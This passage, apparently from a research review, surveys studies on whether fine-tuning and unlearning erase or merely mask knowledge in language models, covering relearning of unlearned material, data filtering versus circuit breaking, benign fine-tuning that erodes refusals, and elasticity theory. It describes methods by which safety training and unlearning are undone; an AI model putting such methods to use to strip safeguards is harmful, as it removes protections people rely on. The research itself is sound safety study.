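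The sign of the bracket determines whether the shift grows or shrinks. At first the new facts' specific parts point to wrong answers, so γ_ind is negative and the shift grows. This growth helps because the state has a fixed length, so a larger shift makes the misleading specific parts smaller. Once the model has learned the new facts, their specific parts point to the right answers and γ_ind becomes positive. The shift now interferes with them, so training reduces it in both the old and new states.

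The effect occurred only when the keys shared a part, the new answers were concentrated in one half, and the network used normalization. With less sharing, or with new answers from both halves, the network forgot only gradually. Without normalization, recall of group A collapsed and never recovered.

### An example with invented scores

Suppose a model scores every possible answer and gives the highest-scoring one. For one old fact, the right answer scores 5 and its closest rival, from the other half of the answers, scores 1. Fine-tuning then adds 6 to the score of every answer in the rival's half.

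| Stage | Right answer | Rival | Model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5 | 1 | Correctly |
| Common shift adds 6 to the rival's half | 5 | 7 | Wrongly |
| Shift subtracted | 5 | 1 | Correctly |
| Common shift, plus drift of −3 and +2 on this fact | 2 | 9 | Wrongly |
| Shift subtracted, drift left in place | 2 | 3 | Wrongly |

The shift is the same for every old fact, so subtracting one number restores them all. The shift also leaves the order within each half unchanged, so the right answer still ranks above the others in its own half. Drift differs from fact to fact, so correcting it would require knowing how far each fact had moved.

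Palit and colleagues did this subtraction in their networks. At the lowest point of the collapse, it raised the simple network's recall of group A from 17% to 100%. In the transformer, it removed the collapse, leaving only a slow decline. When the transformer recalled only 12% of group A, the right answer still ranked first within its own half for 86% of the facts.

Retraining on some of the old facts also improved recall of the others, but mostly while the shift was large. When the researchers mixed 16 of the simple network's 128 old facts into fine-tuning, its lowest recall of the remaining facts was 50%, up from 17% without the mixing. Its final recall was only slightly higher, at 62% instead of 54%, because rehearsing one fact does little to counter the drift in another.

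### The same test in a pretrained model

Palit and colleagues then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. They tracked 422 facts it had already learned and fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new fact. One kind assigned random employers, cities and languages to invented people. The other linked real products to manufacturers that the model hadn't learned.

Recall of the old facts collapsed in both cases but recovered only with the invented people. The researchers' explanation is that an invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the model eventually has to learn each fact separately and the shift stops being useful. A product's name often does give a clue to its maker, so the shift keeps helping with those facts and training never reverses it.

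To test this, they removed the strongest single direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also made the model lose some of the new facts. However, the edited model knew more old facts than the unedited model had at the point in fine-tuning when it knew as many new ones, so the edit did more than reverse the training.

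So ordinary training can mask knowledge as a side effect. More training on the same data may remove the mask or keep it in place, depending on what the new examples have in common. The evidence from real language models is limited, though, because it comes from one small model and the two kinds of new fact also differed in other ways.

The slow erosion lasts, but it isn't removal in the strict sense. After other training had eliminated most of the model's advantage on Zhou's invented facts, relearning them still showed savings of about 18%.

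### Unlearning on purpose

Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as someone's personal data or a dangerous piece of knowledge. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) describes the usual standard: the model should end up like one retrained from scratch without the data. A model can therefore fail by answering too few questions about the deleted data correctly, as well as too many. If the retrained model could work out 30% of the answers from other things it knows, a model that gets only 5% right doesn't meet the standard.

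Retraining a large model costs too much, so most researchers only check whether the unlearned model fails on the material. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that this check can be misleading. In 100 successive rounds of unlearning, they trained Yi-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to predict research abstracts and computer code badly. They then briefly retrained it on the same material. Before unlearning, its accuracy was 78.9% on this material and 65.5% on the material it was supposed to keep.

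| Learning rate of unlearning | Forgotten material, before and after retraining | Other material, before and after retraining | Internal change before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, but retraining restored the first two almost completely and did almost nothing for the third. Xu and colleagues call the forgetting in the first two models reversible and in the third irreversible. They also call forgetting catastrophic when it damages knowledge the model should keep, as it did in all three models.

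The measure in the last column separates the two kinds before any retraining. In each layer, the researchers found the two directions along which the original model's activity varied most. They measured how far the unlearned model's activity had moved in that plane and averaged the distance over all layers. A small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while barely changing most of its internal activity, so a large drop in accuracy can be easy to reverse.

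The recovery of the other material is more convincing, because retraining used only the forgotten abstracts and code and could hardly have taught the model everything else again. Recovery of the forgotten material is weaker evidence, because retraining supplied that material and the experiment had no comparison model that had never been trained on it.

Developers want a model to forget chosen material permanently without losing its other abilities. Xu and colleagues report one possible case, using a method that changes only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after retraining, but accuracy on material the model should have kept also fell, from 65.5% to 51.4%. The retraining also used unrelated data, which made it a weaker test than the main experiments, where retraining on a tenth of the forgotten material was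 enough to restore performance.

There is no fixed threshold of internal change that separates reversible from irreversible forgetting either. In another version of this case, the distance was 11.8, almost the same as in the second row of the table, but accuracy on the forgotten material rose only from 37.8% to 46.9% because the researchers retrained the model on other material. "Irreversible" therefore applies only to the kind and amount of retraining tried, and different retraining might recover the knowledge.

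How easily knowledge can be removed also seems to depend on when the model learned it. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), which covers models that handle images as well as text, reports that unlearning removes pretrained knowledge more slowly than knowledge from fine-tuning, on average across eight methods. The paper's proof suggests that this is because a model can lose a fact it learned in fine-tuning by returning to its earlier weights, without losing its earlier knowledge, but has no such starting point for a fact from pretraining. Many unlearning tests first teach a model invented facts by fine-tuning, so they may make unlearning look easier than it is for pretrained knowledge.

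### Why unrelated training can bring knowledge back

Retraining can restore lost knowledge even when the new data don't contain it. Harvey and Stone described this effect in small networks in their 1996 paper "Unicycling Helps Your French". It may happen because unlearning changes the weights so little that almost any disturbance undoes it, or because the new data push the weights back toward their values before unlearning.

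Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, compared these explanations in two-layer networks that detect logical patterns, such as whether four particular inputs are all on. In networks this small, a researcher can read each pattern directly from the weights. They made the networks forget one pattern, retrained them on the others, and compared two changes in the weights:

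d₀ = original weights − weights after unlearning

d_f = weights after retraining − weights after unlearning

The parallel fraction is the length of the part of d_f that lies along d₀, divided by the length of d_f. Suppose two weights start at (4, 4) and unlearning moves them to (1, 1). If retraining then moves them to (2, 2.2), the parallel fraction is 0.996, because they have moved almost straight back toward (4, 4). If retraining moves them to (2, 0) instead, the fraction is zero, because that move is perpendicular to the line back to (4, 4).

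The average fractions in the experiment were between 0.91 and 1.00, so Kodama and colleagues concluded that random disturbance doesn't explain the recovery well and that retraining tends to restore the original weights. However, the measure ignores which way the weights move along the line, so going from (1, 1) to (0, 0) would also score 1. The return of the forgotten pattern makes reversal more likely, but the fraction was also close to 1 for patterns the networks had never been made to forget, so the high values may partly reflect a tendency for all the weights of one pattern to move together.

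The same experiment contains a rough savings test. One of the unlearning methods trained a new network to imitate the old one on everything except the forgotten pattern. The new network's weights had almost nothing in common with the old ones, so it resembled a network that had never learned the pattern. When the researchers trained it directly on the pattern, it needed a median of 17 passes through the data to learn it. Networks that had unlearned the pattern by the other two methods needed 7 and 10, which would be savings of about 59% and 41%. The comparison is imperfect because the new network was already specialised in the other patterns, which may have slowed it down.

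The form of new training data can matter more than its subject in restoring what a language model has unlearned. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues made a Llama 2 model forget ten invented authors and then retrained it on one of two harmless datasets. The first contained other facts about the same authors, such as their birthplaces. The second contained questions about the full names of different authors, worded like the questions the model had unlearned. With one common unlearning method, the first dataset restored none of the forgotten names, while the second restored them after a few updates.

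Unlearning suppressed the stock phrase "The full name of the author is" more strongly than the name that followed. Retraining the model on this phrase also brought back the name, apparently because the suppressed phrase had been the obstacle. When the researchers reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning, unlearning suppressed the names and the phrasing about equally, and the same retraining no longer restored the names. DPO and similar safety-training methods, when used to make a model forget, were far easier to undo this way than methods designed for unlearning.

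Yoon and colleagues attribute the effect to syntax, but the second dataset matched the forgotten questions in task as well as sentence structure, so it also gave the model practice at naming an author from a description. The result therefore fits Zheng and colleagues' idea that models lose task alignment and regain it through practice. It also resembles the common shift, which acts through whatever the questions share.

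Their evidence from other tests is weaker. They measured similarity by counting the single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. By this measure, meaningless Latin filler and passages about Harry Potter were about equally similar to questions about Harry Potter (0.18 and 0.19). The filler also restored forgotten answers about as well as the passages did. Scores this close can't show much about syntax, and almost any retraining might have worked.

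### Models that never learned the material

Most of these recovery experiments lack a comparison model of realistic size that never had the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models for *Deep Ignorance* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removing text related to hazardous biology from the data for some of them. All the models had the same design and trained on the same number of tokens. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents and 9.4% of those used in midtraining, and they saw no decline in unrelated abilities.

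The researchers tested the models on harmless biology questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

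For comparison, the researchers trained the unfiltered model to scramble its internal activity when the unwanted subject came up, a method called circuit breaking. Before any further training, this model showed about as little knowledge of the subject as the filtered models did, so test scores alone would not have shown which models had never learned it.

The filtered models withstood 10,000 updates of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, which O'Brien and colleagues describe as more than ten times the resistance of existing post-training methods. In earlier studies, other researchers had reversed the effects of such methods within several hundred updates, and often far fewer. O'Brien writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that the filtered models' scores could improve but stayed well below the unfiltered model's.

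After thousands of updates on encyclopedia articles about general subjects, the filtered models showed no more knowledge of specialised biology than before. Under the same training, circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the knowledge reappeared. The articles didn't teach the filtered models this biology, so they could hardly have taught it to the circuit-broken model, which must have had the knowledge all along.

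The filtered models are the control for the savings test because they show how much training it takes to learn the material for the first time. If a filtered model needs more than ten times as much training as a suppressed model to reach the same score, savings are above 90%. O'Brien and colleagues didn't report savings, but the gap they found is large enough to suggest that post-training left most of this knowledge in place.

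Savings could still be somewhat lower than that. The researchers deliberately removed too much text rather than too little, so the filtered models had probably also missed some harmless background that would have helped them learn the subject. Part of their slowness may come from missing this background rather than the facts themselves. A closer control would be a model trained on the same background but not on the facts in the test.

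The filtered models also answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, while the circuit-broken models did not. Filtering removed knowledge but left the ability to read and reason about the subject, whereas circuit breaking interfered with using information in the prompt.

### Why dispositions may behave differently

All these experiments concern facts or skills, and filtering appears to work less well on dispositions. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than models trained on unfiltered data.

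O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because a scientific fact is precise and appears in only a few documents, so a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't easily reconstruct it. Being toxic or complying with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can put such behaviour together from ordinary language and things it learned for other reasons. This is only a hypothesis, but it fits the result in *Alignment Pretraining* that a model trained with very little text about AI still became misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

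If they are right, the quick return of a disposition such as toxicity is much weaker evidence of masking than the quick return of a fact. A suppressed fact that comes back after a few hundred updates has probably survived, because a model that never knew it would take far longer to learn it. But a model that had never been toxic might also become toxic in a few hundred updates. Relearning toxicity would then be hardly any faster than learning it for the first time, even if the old disposition were still in the network.

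## Whether further fine-tuning brings pretrained behaviour back

If post-training only masks a base model's tendencies, training the finished assistant further on harmless data could bring them back. The usual evidence that this happens comes from refusals, which ordinary fine-tuning can greatly weaken.

In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ten harmful examples could undo an assistant's safety training, and that harmless data could weaken it too. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of harmless data on two assistants from 2024, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained each on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, without harmful requests or refusals. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers to harmful requests.

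| Model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 75% | 71% | 2% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7% | 64% | 58% | 5% | 9% |

Fine-tuning on a hundred examples, or about 25 updates, undid most of the safety training when all the weights could change. LoRA, which limits changes to the weights, prevented this at first, but in Llama it no longer did after 5,000 examples. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports a substantial loss of safety after LoRA training on school mathematics problems.

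Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the 100 Alpaca examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data. Its unsafe rate still rose to 53%, compared with 76% for random examples.

Some of this was general damage. Training all of Llama's weights on 5,000 examples lowered its score on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test from 69% to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After 100 examples the score was 55%, so at that point refusals had declined far more than knowledge.

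### Why lost refusals don't show a return to the base model

After further fine-tuning, an assistant might give more unsafe answers because its base model's tendencies have come back, because it has learned from a hundred helpful answers that it should always answer, or because the training has damaged whatever makes it refuse requests it recognises as harmful. A rise in the rate of unsafe answers is not enough alone to tell these causes apart.

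Guo and colleagues favour the explanation that harmless fine-tuning damages a model's refusal behaviour rather than restoring the base model. They converted the model's internal state at each layer into scores for possible next words. After the harmless training, the scores for words that begin a refusal still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a helpful answer rose higher. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result in models that take sound as input, where fine-tuning suppressed refusals but preserved the detection of harm. If the mechanism for refusing survives, the model hasn't reverted to its base model, even if it now answers the same requests.

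Their other evidence that safety training survives is weaker. Ten safety examples brought the unsafe rate back to zero, but this test, like the similar one by Zheng and colleagues, had no comparison model without safety training. Starting the reply with "I'm sorry" cut the unsafe rate from 60% to 2% in a version of Llama that had received 10,000 extra safety examples before the harmless training. But Qi, Panda and colleagues found that base models also continue a refusal when given its opening words, so the drop can't show that anything survived from safety training.

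*Re-Emergent Misalignment* argues that further fine-tuning does bring pretrained behaviour back. It compares the probabilities that three versions of a model give to the words of a harmful reply. The base model and the version fine-tuned on insecure code both gave the reply a fairly high probability, while the ordinary assistant did not. A return to the base model would produce this result, but any damage to safety training would also make such a reply more likely. Evidence of a return would have to show that the base and fine-tuned models also give similar probabilities to a wide range of texts that safety training had not suppressed.

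Fine-tuned models don't all change in the same direction. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma 3 12B with the assistants they came from. The changes varied by model and by type of behaviour, and on copyright both groups became safer on average. A general return to the base model's behaviour would explain the copyright result only if post-training had made the assistants less safe on copyright.

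### The theory of elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reason to expect pretrained behaviour to truly return. The argument starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. If a model assigns probability p to the next token, an ideal code needs −log₂ p bits to store that token, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 takes 10. Training a model to predict a dataset therefore also trains it to compress that dataset.

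A model of limited size can't compress everything perfectly. Ji and colleagues picture each dataset as a tree of possible texts. In their account, a model stores only the top layers of the tree, and larger models store more layers. When one model compresses several datasets, the largest dataset has the most influence on what the model stores.

Their theorem covers a large pretraining dataset D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂ and a still smaller new dataset D₃. If k = |D₁| / |D₂|, then as D₃ grows,

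change in compression of D₂ ≈ constant × k × change in compression of D₁

For Olmo 3, pretraining used about 130 times as many tokens as supervised fine-tuning, so k would be about 130. Ignoring the constant, new training would then disturb what the model learned in fine-tuning roughly 130 times as much as what it learned in pretraining. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

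The theorem assumes that the model learns from all three datasets together, so it doesn't describe how developers train assistants. In practice, the model sees the new data last, without pretraining text to help it retain what it learned earlier. Ji and colleagues also read the theorem as showing that compression of both earlier datasets gets worse, at very different speeds. That would mean the model forgets them unevenly, whereas a return to pretrained behaviour would require it to fit its pretraining data better than it did before the new training.

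The proof also contains an approximation that changes its result. Let X₁ and X₂ be how common a given text is in D₁ and D₂, scaled so that the average is 1. As D₃ grows relative to D₂, the code for the pretraining data shortens at the rate

average of [X₁ / (kX₁ + X₂)] − 1/(k + 1)

The proof replaces kX₁ + X₂ with kX₁, which makes this slightly positive. But the dropped term is as large as the answer, and the exact value is negative. For example, if k is 100 and each text is equally likely to be half or one and a half times as common as average, the code for the pretraining data gets longer at a rate of 0.00003, while the code for the alignment data gets shorter at a rate of 0.003. This happens because unrelated new data make the model's predictions more even, which helps slightly with any data that pretraining had prepared it badly for. The theorem's assumptions therefore don't lead to elasticity,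 so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

### The resistance experiment

Ji and colleagues divide elasticity into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is the quick return of that behaviour after fine-tuning.

One experiment tested whether models resist fine-tuning by training Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B on each of three datasets and saving a checkpoint after each third of the data. Each checkpoint then answered new prompts. For each pair of checkpoints, the earlier one was trained on the later one's answers (forwards) and the later one on the earlier one's answers (backwards). The training error was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. Between the first two checkpoints of Llama 2 7B on Alpaca, it was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 backwards and 0.1721 forwards.

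The consistency is impressive, but the same result could appear if models simply relearn recent outputs easily. Going backwards returned the later checkpoint to a state it had passed through a short time before, while the earlier checkpoint had never produced the later one's answers. The experiment did not include training a checkpoint on the base model's own answers.

Training error is also an imperfect measure of how hard a change is. On a fixed set of answers,

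error = unpredictability of the answers themselves + distance between the answers and the model's predictions

If the answers in one direction have an unpredictability of 0.15 and those in the other 0.19, the errors will differ by 0.04 even when the model is equally far from both.

A better test would distinguish a return to recent behaviour from a return to pretrained behaviour. Researchers could train a base model to be very safe, then train it partway back towards its original behaviour. Elasticity predicts that it would then be easier to train the model the rest of the way back than to make it very safe again. If models simply relearn recent outputs easily, making it very safe again should be easier.

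### The rebound experiments

To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained base models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of one behaviour, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of its opposite. They used positive then negative film reviews, and separately safe then unsafe answers. In Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B, models first trained on more positive or safe examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended up worse than those of models trained on fewer. The decline then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the model nearing its pretraining distribution.

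Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones showed a steeper early decline and a slower later one. The same trend appeared across checkpoints of TinyLlama, a small open model, taken after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and across earlier ones taken after 0.1 to 1 trillion. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also rebounded on film reviews. On the same task, the pattern appeared when the second round used DPO, and when training taught negative reviews first and positive ones afterwards.

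Ordinary learning often produces a fast decline that then slows down. Suppose a model writes a positive review with probability s. Each update on a negative review lowers the log-odds of a positive one by ηs, where η is the learning rate. This change is nine times as large when s is 90% as when it is 10%, so the updates shrink as the model learns, even though the calculation assumes nothing about pretraining.

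It doesn't explain the most surprising part of the result, which is why models trained on more positive examples ended up lower than the others. Training on 10,000 reviews may also teach a model how to write reviews, so that a few negative ones then only have to change the sentiment. Larger or longer-trained models might also learn faster from any new data, which would explain the effects of size and pretraining. Training the same models on an unrelated new task would have helped to test this.

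The bigger problem is that the second dataset taught the opposite of the first. A model moving from very positive to very negative has to pass its original level, whether or not it has any tendency to return there. The formal definition of elasticity also allows this kind of data. It requires only that a much smaller dataset can bring the model back close to its starting point, with no comparison to a model that never had the original behaviour.

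### Rebound without a pull towards pretraining

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a different explanation from the equations for supervised fine-tuning. They split each change in a model's behaviour into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions. In a simplified version,

rebound force = −a·Pₐ + (1 − a)·Pₙ

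where a is the probability that the model will give an aligned answer. Pₐ and Pₙ measure how narrow its aligned and non-aligned answers are, and each equals 1 if the model always picks the same next token.

If a is 0.9 and both kinds of answer have a narrowness of 0.5, the force is −0.45 + 0.05 = −0.4, which pushes the model away from aligned answers. If a is 0.1, the force is +0.4, which pushes the model towards them. If the model always refuses in the same words, Pₐ is 1, and at a = 0.9 the force more than doubles, to −0.85.

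Pretraining enters this formula only through its effect on the model's current predictions. The force opposes any extreme state, and it cancels out when the new data match what the model would have written. The derivation assumes fairly short fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues couldn't measure the forces in a real language model, so their experiments test only whether behaviour changes as the theory predicts.

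Base models fine-tuned on safe answers and then on unsafe ones quickly returned to their original level, however long the safety training had lasted. Models trained on misaligned answers recovered just as quickly when fine-tuned on harmless data. Both results fit elasticity, but they also fit a tendency to move away from whatever state the model is in.

Huang and colleagues then varied the safety training data, from one fixed refusal to answers in many styles. Among models that started equally safe, those trained on narrower data lost their safety faster, even when the later training used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety. Training on Alpaca is closer to a fair test than training on unsafe answers. But every model had also trained on Alpaca just before its safety training, so the models may have been returning to their behaviour at that stage rather than to their pretrained behaviour.

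Their last experiment is effectively a savings test for dispositions. They trained models on a behaviour, trained it away until the models scored about the same as the original model, and then taught it again. Models that were initially trained on the behaviour for longer relearned it faster. This held for safe answers, emergent misalignment, and positive and negative film reviews. A model can therefore score like its base model but respond differently to further training.

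The result also supports the other explanation of the resistance experiment, because the models relearned a recent behaviour more easily even when doing so moved them away from their pretrained level. The control model had received less of the same training, rather than none. The behaviour came from fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show whether a pretrained disposition leaves the same kind of traces after post-training.

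### Applying elasticity to single examples

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, used elasticity to predict which harmless examples do the most damage. They reasoned that an example that would change the weights a lot probably trains the model to behave unlike an assistant, and so may reverse what post-training did. They ranked 15,000 general instructions by the size of this change (the gradient) and trained on the top 3,000, the middle 3,000 or a random 3,000.

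Fine-tuning on the examples with the largest gradients weakened safety most. In Qwen2.5 7B, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time before fine-tuning, 5.8% after fine-tuning on examples with mid-sized gradients, 12.7% after random examples and 18.4% after those with the largest gradients. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 3.2%, 4.9%, 9.8% and 15.1%.

Bach and colleagues also measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its base model and the original assistant. These measurements are the best evidence for elasticity with harmless data.

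| Model and training examples | Distance from base model | Distance from original assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, middle gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, middle gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |

The large-gradient examples left both models closer to their base models, although Llama was still far closer to the original assistant. But these examples were mostly tasks with very short answers, such as classification, where the assistant would normally have written much more. Base models are less prone to writing long, helpful explanations, so the data could have made the models more like them by teaching brevity, without any elastic force.

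Bach and colleagues also looked for direct evidence of reversal by comparing the gradients with the direction from the assistant's weights to the base model's. They found small differences in the last layer and none in the middle layers, and call this evidence preliminary. Their method of filtering out large-gradient examples may work well whether or not elasticity is the reason.

### Harmless training on models with known base rates

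*Alignment Pretraining* includes a more direct test. Tice and colleagues already knew how often each of their base models chose the misaligned action, so they could see whether further training returned the finished assistants to those rates. They trained the assistants on 1.86 million conversations containing multiple-choice questions and Python code. This came to about 728 million tokens, nearly a fifth as much text as the original supervised fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour generally stayed at the level it had reached after post-training.

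The rates generally held steady throughout the training, and Tice and colleagues concluded that they saw no sign of elasticity in this setting.

How much this counts against elasticity depends on how far the models could have returned to their pretrained behaviour. The table uses the article-based questions and, for the assistants, the prompt "You are an AI assistant", which is closest to the prompt the base models received.

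| Text about AI in pretraining | Base model | After post-training | Change needed for a full return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 41% | +4 points |
| Filtered out | 31% | 31% | None |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 27% | +24 points |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 12% | −3 points |

Post-training had barely changed three of the four models under this prompt, so they could have returned fully to their pretrained behaviour and still shown almost no change. The unfiltered model's lower rate of 34% depended on the longer prompt, whose effect further training wouldn't necessarily undo. Most of the evidence therefore comes from a single run of the model pretrained on documents about misaligned AI.

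The new data were also similar to what the models had already been trained on. The multiple-choice questions had appeared in both midtraining and supervised fine-tuning, and the Python examples came from the same family of datasets as the post-training data. Training on such data might have reinforced post-training instead of disturbing it. The measure was sensitive enough to detect a change, because the models' scores on it rose substantially after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

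### Why the experiments disagree

The two sets of results conflict much less than they seem to, because Ji and colleagues taught models the opposite behaviour and Tice and colleagues taught them something unrelated. A model can learn bad behaviour quickly from bad examples and still not start behaving badly when it is trained on Python.

The two studies also measured different things. Guo and colleagues counted unsafe answers to harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues had models choose between two described actions. A model could easily keep choosing the honest action in such a test but stop refusing to explain how to make a weapon. Tice and colleagues didn't report refusals in this test, so their result doesn't contradict the finding that harmless training weakens refusals.

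The breadth of post-training may also affect how easily it is reversed. Ji and colleagues trained base models on at most 10,000 examples of a single behaviour, whereas Tice and colleagues used over 2 million conversations on many subjects, followed by preference training. If narrow training is easier to reverse, as Huang and colleagues found, the small experiments probably exaggerate how quickly a fully trained assistant would lose what it learned in post-training.

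There is good evidence that further fine-tuning can quickly damage refusals, but little evidence that it moves models back towards their pretrained dispositions in general. The main exception is the distances reported by Bach and colleagues, which the short answers in their data could explain.

### A test that could settle it

The clearest test would compare two models that misbehaved at different rates before post-training but at the same rate after it. Suppose one base model misbehaves 50% of the time and another 10%, and post-training brings both to 25%. Researchers would then fine-tune both on the same unrelated data. If elasticity is the cause of any change, the first model's rate should rise towards 50% and the second's should fall towards 10%. If the cause is general damage or something learned from the new data, both rates should move in the same direction.

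Tice and colleagues' suite contains a similar pair of models. The base model trained on text about misaligned AI started at 51%, and the one trained on filtered data started at 31%. Post-training brought the first down to 27% and left the second at 31%. If elasticity were strong, the first should have climbed well above the second during the harmless training, but Tice and colleagues report no such rise.

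A decisive version of the experiment would use the same model design, post-training recipe, learning rate and number of updates for both models, and would repeat each run several times. The new data should resemble neither the post-training examples, which could preserve the post-trained behaviour, nor the pretraining text, which could move the models back towards their pretrained behaviour. The researchers should also measure refusals, other dispositions and general knowledge, to tell whether pretrained behaviour has returned or the model has been damaged. If both models stayed at 25%, the researchers would still need a savings test to rule out a more robust mask.

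## Whether safety training lasts longer when it starts in pretraining

Fine-tuning on harmless data can quickly weaken an assistant's tendency to refuse harmful requests. This may be because fine-tuning only makes shallow changes. It may also be because developers usually teach refusal late, after the model has learned how to handle almost everything else. If timing is the cause, a model that learns to refuse during pretraining should keep refusing through more fine-tuning. By the same reasoning, bad habits learned in pretraining should be hard to train away.

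To test whether safety training lasts longer when it starts in pretraining, researchers need models that behave equally safely after post-training but learned to do so at different stages. They can then train all the models on the same new data and measure how much of the safe behaviour each one loses. If some lose more than others, the models must have differed in a way that the earlier tests of behaviour missed.

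*Safety Pretraining* (2025) reports that safety training lasts longer when it starts in pretraining. Its models were pretrained on web text in which another language model had rewritten harmful passages as cautionary explanations or refusals. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, they complied with harmful requests only slightly more often than before, while models that had received safety training only in post-training became much less safe. But the safety-pretrained models were also trained on far more text about safety, so the difference could be due to the amount of safety training, its timing, or both.

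### Moving some of the data earlier

In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of when a model sees data from the effect of how much it sees. They used text about music, text about chemistry, and general instructions instead of safety data. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on a target dataset, and then fine-tuned them on 200 million tokens of other data. They varied how much of the target dataset they also mixed into pretraining, from none to all of it. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a pattern similar to that of the smaller models.

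In one series of experiments, the models' pretraining data included different amounts of text about music. Post-training then continued until the models stopped improving at predicting such text, by which point they all did about equally well. After later fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music.

Those models had also trained on the music data more often, so Feng and colleagues ran a second series in which every model trained on each text once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving more of the data into pretraining made the models worse at music right after post-training but better at it after the chemistry training. They report that retention kept improving as the pretraining share rose, but conclude that the best split lies between the extremes. That split is probably a compromise between learning the material well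 and retaining it.

Their explanation comes from a simplified network with two layers, in which the strength of a feature is the product of two weights:

s = w₁w₂

Training changes w₁ and w₂ each in proportion to the other, so if both are zero, neither can change, however useful the feature would be. Ordinary pretraining leaves a feature at zero if only the target data use it, so post-training has to alter features that other tasks share. Later fine-tuning overwrites those changes. If pretraining includes some of the target data, the specialised features grow above zero and post-training can build on them. Fine-tuning on later tasks that don't use these features doesn't change them.

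Even a small share of target data can be enough. If the target data require a feature of strength β and make up a fraction α of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength is αβ. A feature of strength 100 that matters in 1% of the text therefore competes with ordinary features of strength 1.

Weights in a real network are rarely exactly zero, and fine-tuning seems to create some new features, so the explanation can describe only a tendency. The explanation may also fit music better than refusals. Training on chemistry texts is unlikely to disturb features used only for music, but almost any further chat training affects how a model begins its answers, which is what ordinary safety training mostly changes.

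In the smaller models, Feng and colleagues reduced later forgetting further by mixing 1% general web text into the post-training data or by randomly switching off parts of the network during post-training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) finds that models lost less of their general knowledge when fine-tuned on a specialised dataset if they had already seen it repeatedly in pretraining.

### The last 500 million tokens of pretraining

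Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, ran a similar test on refusals. They made six copies of a version of OLMo 2 1B that had been trained on 49 billion tokens, then trained each copy on 500 million more tokens of one kind of text: ordinary web text, differently filtered web text, mathematics, artificial educational text, writing about norms and AI behaviour, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

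All six copies then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same preference training for general helpfulness. After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety versions were within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions. The researchers then measured refusal erosion:

erosion = refusal rate after supervised fine-tuning − refusal rate after preference training

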